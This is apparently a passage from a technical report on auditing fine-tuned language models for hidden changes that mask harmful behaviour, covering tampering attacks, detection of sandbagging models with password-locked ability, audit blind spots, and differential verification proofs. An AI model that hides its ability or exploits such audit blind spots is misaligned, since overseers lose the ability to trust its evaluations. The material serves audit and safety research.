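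Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks on each model with the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. It also did at least as well on 60 models against a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. If fine-tuning can't bring back suppressed knowledge, an untried prompt probably can't either. The exceptions show that this isn't guaranteed, and all 65 models came from the same original.

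The rule is less useful for refusals. A few training steps can't teach a model much biology, so a large gain suggests that the model already had the knowledge. But a few steps can teach almost any model to comply with dangerous requests. Hossain and colleagues found a form of tampering that defeated each of the 21 models they tested. An auditor therefore learns little about a compensated change from successful tampering alone, and learns more by checking whether the changed model starts complying sooner, or after weaker tampering, than the base model does.

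### Exposure, damage or new learning?

A disturbed model may start giving harmful answers because the disturbance exposed something that fine-tuning had hidden. But it may also have damaged the model's ability to refuse, or taught the model to comply. To separate these explanations, the auditor runs the base model through the identical procedure, with the same training examples in the same order, the same choice of trainable weights and the same noise. If h is the logit of a harmful answer, the effect of interest is

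(h_tuned after − h_tuned before) − (h_base after − h_base before).

When the two models agree before the test, this is simply the gap between them afterwards.

Fine-tuning of any kind might make a model easier to disturb, so the auditor needs a second control besides the base model. This should be a harmless model fine-tuned from the same base, with the same method and a similar amount and type of data, but without the suspected content. A developer can train one fairly easily, but an outside auditor may have to ask for one. The next table shows the pattern each explanation predicts for the rate of harmful answers and for the model's score on general tests.

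| Explanation | Model under audit | Base model | Harmless fine-tuned model | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of a hidden effect | Rises | Little change | Little change | Mostly intact |
| Damage | Rises | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| New learning | Rises | Rises | Rises | Mostly intact |
| Fine-tuned models are easier to disturb | Rises | Little change | Rises | Either |

The gain from fine-tuning will often be a mixture of hidden ability and something else. Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which one team built sandbagging models and harmless decoys, and another team tried to tell them apart. The second team's best method was to fine-tune each model on a single correct answer and measure how much its score rose. This always removed the sandbagging. But in one sandbagging model, it raised accuracy on a set of hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, while supplying the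 password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from fine-tuning was not the ability that the password unlocked.

Harmless models also improved. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect it of sandbagging. Even with this method, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train on the hacking tasks. The decoys also had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which triggered other detection methods. Harmless controls for an audit should include some such quirks, because real fine-tuned models have them.

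Che and colleagues' results include a partial check for new learning. Their best tampering attack raised the original model's accuracy only from 0.70 to 0.71, so the training added little to what that model already knew. A stronger control would be a model that had never learned the biology. One of their attacks is unlikely to teach a model much about dangerous biology because it trains on ordinary Wikipedia text.

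The auditor also needs positive controls, which are models with a planted compensated change. The auditor can make one by training a copy of the base model to answer dangerous requests, freezing the weights that changed, and then training other weights until the logits on ordinary prompts match those of the base. The auditor should then confirm that the two sets of changes cancel by resetting each separately, as in the four-version test. Otherwise, the control may contain a behaviour that is only inactive on ordinary prompts, and it would measure how well the test finds triggers rather than compensated changes.

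A test should be tried on more than one planted case, and the cases should differ in how strong the harmful push is, where the compensator is, and whether it is always active or acts only as a backup. If the test detects 16 of 20 such cases, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. Taylor and colleagues built ten models in all and concluded that this was too few to estimate detection rates.

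### How much does a clean result lower the risk?

Suppose that, before testing, an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a fine-tuned model has a harmful compensated change. The test detects 80% of such changes and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless models. Out of 1,000 models like this one:

| | Test raises an alarm | Test is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compensated change | 40 | 10 | 50 |
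| No such change | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

After a clean result, the probability that a harmful change exists is 10/865, or about 1.2%. An alarm raises it to 40/135, or about 30%, which is a reason to investigate further but not proof of a problem. Neither figure measures how often the model would give harmful answers if such a change exists.

As with a prompt search, a clean result is weaker evidence if the detection rate is low. If the 80% comes from 20 planted cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A clean result would leave 2.5% at the low end of that range and 0.35% at the high end.

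### Combining several tests

Multiplying the four tests' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if the tests fail independently, meaning that a harmful change missed by one test is no more likely than any other harmful change to be missed by the next. In that case, four tests that each miss 20% of harmful changes would together miss 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

Suppose instead that no test can distinguish a fifth of harmful changes from harmless ones, and that each test detects 97.5% of the other harmful changes. Each test also flags 10% of the undetectable changes by chance, so its overall detection rate is still 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 97.5% = 80%. The table compares the probability of harm after one, two or four clean results, starting from 5%.

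| Clean results | Tests fail independently | Tests share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.013% | 1.0% |

If the four tests share a blind spot, the first rules out most of the changes that any of them could find, and the other three add almost nothing. An auditor who multiplied their results as if the tests were independent would understate the remaining risk about eightyfold.

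The invented example has blind spots of this kind. The next table shows the result each test would give if run identically on the fine-tuned and base models. "Training" covers both limited-parameter fine-tuning and tampering by fine-tuning.

| Compensated change | Training | Logit amplification | Weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, with each coefficient a single weight | Missed | Missed | Missed |
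| Exact, with B's coefficient a product of weights | Found | Missed | Found |
| Slight leak, with each coefficient a single weight | Mostly missed | Found | Mostly missed |
| Any of these, if no test prompt activates A or B | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The danger in the last row is probably the most common in practice, because an auditor is likely to score every test with the same set of dangerous requests. If component A responds to chemistry and all the requests are about hacking, all four tests could come back clean because none of them includes a chemistry request.

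Che and colleagues' data suggest that real tests also overlap. Across their 65 models, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, though many of the models were snapshots from the same training run, which may exaggerate the overlap. The attacks were still not interchangeable. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict how well the best prompt attack would work, they reached a correlation of 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when they could also choose tampering attacks.

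An auditor can measure how much the tests' misses overlap by running every test on the same planted cases and counting the cases that all of them miss. If four tests each miss the same four models out of 20, the combined detection rate is 80%, not the 99.8% expected if the misses were independent. Another test, such as a prompt search or a comparison of the quantised models, is worth adding if it catches some of those four.

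## Can a change be proved harmless?

A proof would cover every input, including those that no search has found. For some internal changes, the proof takes one line of algebra.

Take a neuron with a ReLU activation, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With input weights w, bias b and output weights v, it adds v · max(0, w·x + b) to the residual stream. Now double w and b, and halve v. Doubling a number never changes its sign, so

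(v/2) · max(0, 2w·x + 2b) = (v/2) · 2 · max(0, w·x + b) = v · max(0, w·x + b).

An auditor comparing activations would see that this neuron's activation had doubled, but the halved output weights cancel the doubling on every input. The output also stays the same if the activation is scaled by any other positive factor and the output weights are divided by that factor, or if a layer's neurons are reordered together with their weights. On a computer, however, these changes can cause tiny differences in the output. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*.

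The algebra doesn't cover what happens once the weights change. Suppose the neuron has one positive input and starts with w = v = 1. As in the earlier example where component B's coefficient was a product of two weights, one training step changes vw in proportion to v² + w². That sum is 2 for the original neuron but 4.25 for the rescaled one, where w = 2 and v = 0.5, so the two models no longer agree after the step.

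Rounding the weights also makes the original and rescaled neurons differ. Suppose w and v are both 0.26 in the original neuron, and 0.52 and 0.13 in the rescaled one, so their product is 0.0676 in both. If other weights in their groups fix the rounding step at 0.1, the original weights both round to 0.3, and their product becomes 0.09. The rescaled weights round to 0.5 and 0.1, and their product becomes 0.05.

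### Bounding the difference between two models

Ordinary fine-tuning rarely produces changes that cancel exactly, so it is more useful to bound how much the outputs can differ. Differential verification tries to prove that two networks f and f′ satisfy |f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x in a region X.

Finding the range of each network's output separately and then subtracting can overestimate how much the networks differ, because it ignores that both receive the same input. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, give the example of f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x, with x between −1 and 1. The separate ranges are −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, so subtracting them allows a difference of up to 4.1. The real difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1.

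Their tool, ReluDiff, pairs each neuron with its counterpart and carries the difference forward layer by layer. If two matching neurons have values x and y, and the next layer multiplies them by w and w′, the new difference is

wx − w′y = w(x − y) + (w − w′)y.

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds whatever the new weights contribute. A ReLU cannot enlarge the result. If the bound at the output is too wide, the tool splits the input region and recomputes the bound on each part. It stops when it has a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

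For two identical networks, both terms are zero in every layer, so the proof is immediate. Paulsen and colleagues gave two older tools, which analyse one network at a time, a combined network that subtracts a network from itself, and neither tool could complete the proof.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) tightened the bounds further by letting the limits on a difference vary with the neuron's input instead of keeping them constant. In a small example where the second network's weights are rounded to whole numbers, subtracting separate ranges gives a difference between −21.8 and 21.1. The range narrows to −3.1 to 2.6 with ReluDiff and −1.65 to 1.18 with NeuroDiff.

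In the invented example of components A and B, the fine-tuned model's harmful logit differs from the base model's by 3s − 3t. If s and t can vary independently from 0 to 1, the difference lies between −3 and 3, and the probability of a harmful answer could reach 27%. If s and t never differ by more than 0.1, the difference lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and the probability stays below 2.5%. But someone has to prove that the 0.1 limit holds for every input in the region, and the foreign-language prompt would violate it.

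Compensated changes are hard for these tools because tracking differences works best when the differences are small in every layer. A alone creates a difference of up to 3, which disappears only when B acts, so the tool has to track how s and t depend on the same text. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the problem with y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. In the sum y₁ + y₂ the x₂ terms cancel, leaving 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that stores only the range of each y misses the cancellation and gives −4 to 4. Storing each y as a formula in the inputs gives the exact answer, though such formulas become approximate once the network is nonlinear.

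### What the tools have proved

Paulsen and colleagues compared 49 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human movement with copies whose weights were cut from 32 to 16 bits. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved 745 of 842 properties, while two older tools each proved at most 413. NeuroDiff used the same networks with larger input regions.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) studied a change closer to fine-tuning in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. They removed 21% or 51% of the weights from digit classifiers, then trained the remaining network further to regain accuracy. The table gives results for the digit classifiers, whose input pixels range from 0 to 255. The proofs show that the original and changed networks' scores differ by at most 1, when scores typically run from about −10 to 10.

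| Tool | Change to the network | Hidden layers | Permitted changes to an image | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReluDiff | Weights cut to 16 bits | 4 × 1,024 neurons | Any 3 chosen pixels, without limit | 100 of 100 |
| ReluDiff | Weights cut to 16 bits | 4 × 1,024 neurons | Every pixel by up to 3 | 22 of 100 |
| NeuroDiff | Weights cut to 16 bits | 4 × 1,024 neurons | 24 chosen pixels, without limit | 99 of 100 |
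| NeuroDiff | Weights cut to 16 bits | 4 × 1,024 neurons | 27 chosen pixels, without limit | 83 of 100 |
| VeryDiff (Teuber and colleagues) | Pruned and retrained | Up to 3 × 1,024 neurons | Every pixel by 3 to 6, or 15 to 24 chosen pixels | 484 of 3,200 |

The last row is the most relevant to an auditor and has the lowest success rate, about 15%. VeryDiff found counterexamples in another 310 cases and left the rest undecided. The rows can't be used to rank the tools, because VeryDiff had only two minutes per case on an ordinary desktop processor, while the others had 30 minutes. Within Teuber and colleagues' own experiments, though, tracking differences helped less when the two networks' weights differed more, and less in networks with four hidden layers than in those with two.

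These proofs also apply to idealised arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues point out that available equivalence tools do not properly account for rounding errors when the network runs.

### Which standard should a proof meet?

Exact equivalence requires two models to produce identical outputs. Bounded difference allows their outputs to differ by up to ε, and the same-top-answer standard requires only that both models rank the same answer first. A pair of models can meet one standard and fail another, as three cases from the invented example show.

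| Harmful logit, base to fine-tuned | Probability of harmful answer | Exact equivalence | Difference of at most 0.3 | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −1 | 1.8% to 27% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| −0.02 to 0.02 | 49.5% to 50.5% | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| −4 to −7 | 1.8% to 0.09% | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The same-top-answer standard is inadequate for a model that samples its answers because, in the first case, refusal stays more likely even though the harmful answer becomes fifteen times as probable. Exact equivalence is too strict for almost any real fine-tuning. Bounded difference fits the definition of harmlessness best, but only an upper limit is necessary, since a drop in the harmful logit (the third case) is not a safety problem. In this two-answer example, an upper limit of 0.3 on the logit difference keeps the harmful answer's probability from rising by more than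 7.5 percentage points, whatever the base model's logit.

Proving that two networks give the same top answer was easier than proving that they differ only slightly. On slightly smaller regions, Teuber and colleagues proved that their retrained digit classifiers gave the same top answer in 1,433 of 2,400 cases. When they also tracked the difference between the networks, they proved it in 1,401. The proof had to cover cases where the first network prefers its top answer by only a tiny margin. Even a small difference could reverse the order in those cases, so computing the extra bounds took time without helping.

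They therefore propose requiring the same top answer only where the original network's confidence is at least δ. At that confidence, the original's top answer leads every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)) logits, or 2.2 when δ is 0.9. The requirement is still hard to meet over large regions. For small classifiers of particle-physics data, VeryDiff proved it in 77 of 1,600 cases and found real disagreements in 1,427. An auditor could use it to show that refusal is still the fine-tuned model's top answer wherever the base model is confident in refusing, but the first case in the table would pass that test too.

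### Why language models are harder

The largest digit network in these experiments has about 4 million weights, and a language model with 8 billion weights has two thousand times as many. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for one network with over a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer, and they used it to measure memory use. They also completed a proof for an image classifier.

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) identifies only a few works on verifying transformers, all about whether small changes to an input alter the answer. In their report on a 2025 competition between verification tools, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list two that accept transformers. No published proof appears to limit how much two full-sized language models can differ over a useful range of prompts.

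Faster computers alone may not fix this. Teuber and colleagues prove that checking whether two ReLU networks give the same top answer is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied simplified transformers in which each attention head attends to a single position. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same texts, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete, a much harder class of problem. Both results concern the worst case, and a particular pair can be easy to check, as the rescaled neuron shows.

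A proof also has to cover a defined set of inputs, which is harder to specify for text than for images. For an image, the set can be every version in which each pixel is within 3 of its original value, and everything in that set is an image. A similar box around a prompt's internal representation would contain many points that no text produces, and could miss a rewording with the same meaning. Listing the prompts instead is infeasible for open-ended text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, argue that a proof needs a structured set of inputs, such as one that a grammar defines. Nobody has a grammar for dangerous requests, so the auditor has to choose a narrower set and may leave out the prompts that matter.

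Any bound gets looser as answers get longer. *The Illusion of Equivalency* writes the probability of an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If every logit in the fine-tuned model is within 0.005 of the base model's, the logarithm of each token's probability differs by at most 0.01. Over 500 tokens, these differences could add up to 5, so one model could be 148 times as likely as the other to write a particular answer. The limit of 1 used in the digit experiments would guarantee practically nothing for an answer this long. The region also has to include the text the models might write while answering.

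### What a partial proof can add

A bound on one component can cover every prompt. Rescaling the residual stream limits the length of the vector that reaches a component. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that length is typically about 64, ignoring learned scaling factors. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by D, and D stretches no vector by more than a factor of 0.001, the matrix's output changes by at most about 0.064 on any text. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) derives bounds of this general kind for attention heads and MLPs in quantised transformers, and combines them into an error budget for the whole model.

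Such a budget can become useless when many layers follow the change. If each of 30 later layers could double a difference, the worst case would grow a billionfold, even if differences never grow that much on real text. Component bounds are therefore most informative near the output, where they can help an auditor set aside small changes and spend time on larger ones.

An auditor could also try to prove that the cancellation itself holds. Suppose A and B are small groups of neurons in the same layer, so that they read the same vector x. Their combined contribution to the harmful logit is then a network with one hidden layer, which may be small enough for existing tools to bound. If that contribution is at most 0.3 for every x of the permitted length, no prompt could make A and B directly raise the logit by more than 0.3, whether by separating A from B or by overloading B. Later components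 might still respond to what A and B write in other directions, so the auditor would need to bound the whole combined output of A and B to rule out indirect effects. If A and B are in different layers, the proof must also cover everything between them, including any backup that scores from the intact model can provably miss.

When the proof fails, the counterexample is a vector that may not correspond to any text. The auditor can still use it to decide what to look for in a prompt search.

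If the set of prompts is narrow enough, every prompt can be tested without special tools. For example, a template with three gaps and 50 possible words for each gap produces 125,000 prompts. Running both models on all of them establishes the largest difference in their next-token logits, to within the reproducibility of the hardware. This covers the worst prompt in the set, whereas a random sample with no failures bounds only the average failure rate.

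Each proof applies to particular weights, so a compressed model needs a new one. However, *MUC-G4* (2025) reports that parts of a proof for an original network often remain valid for its quantised version, though they are less useful after pruning. An auditor can also make a component's bound allow for later training. If that training adds a change to the matrix that multiplies no vector's length by more than r, the matrix's output on a given x of length 64 moves by at most a further 64r. The developer can enforce that limit only on its own servers.
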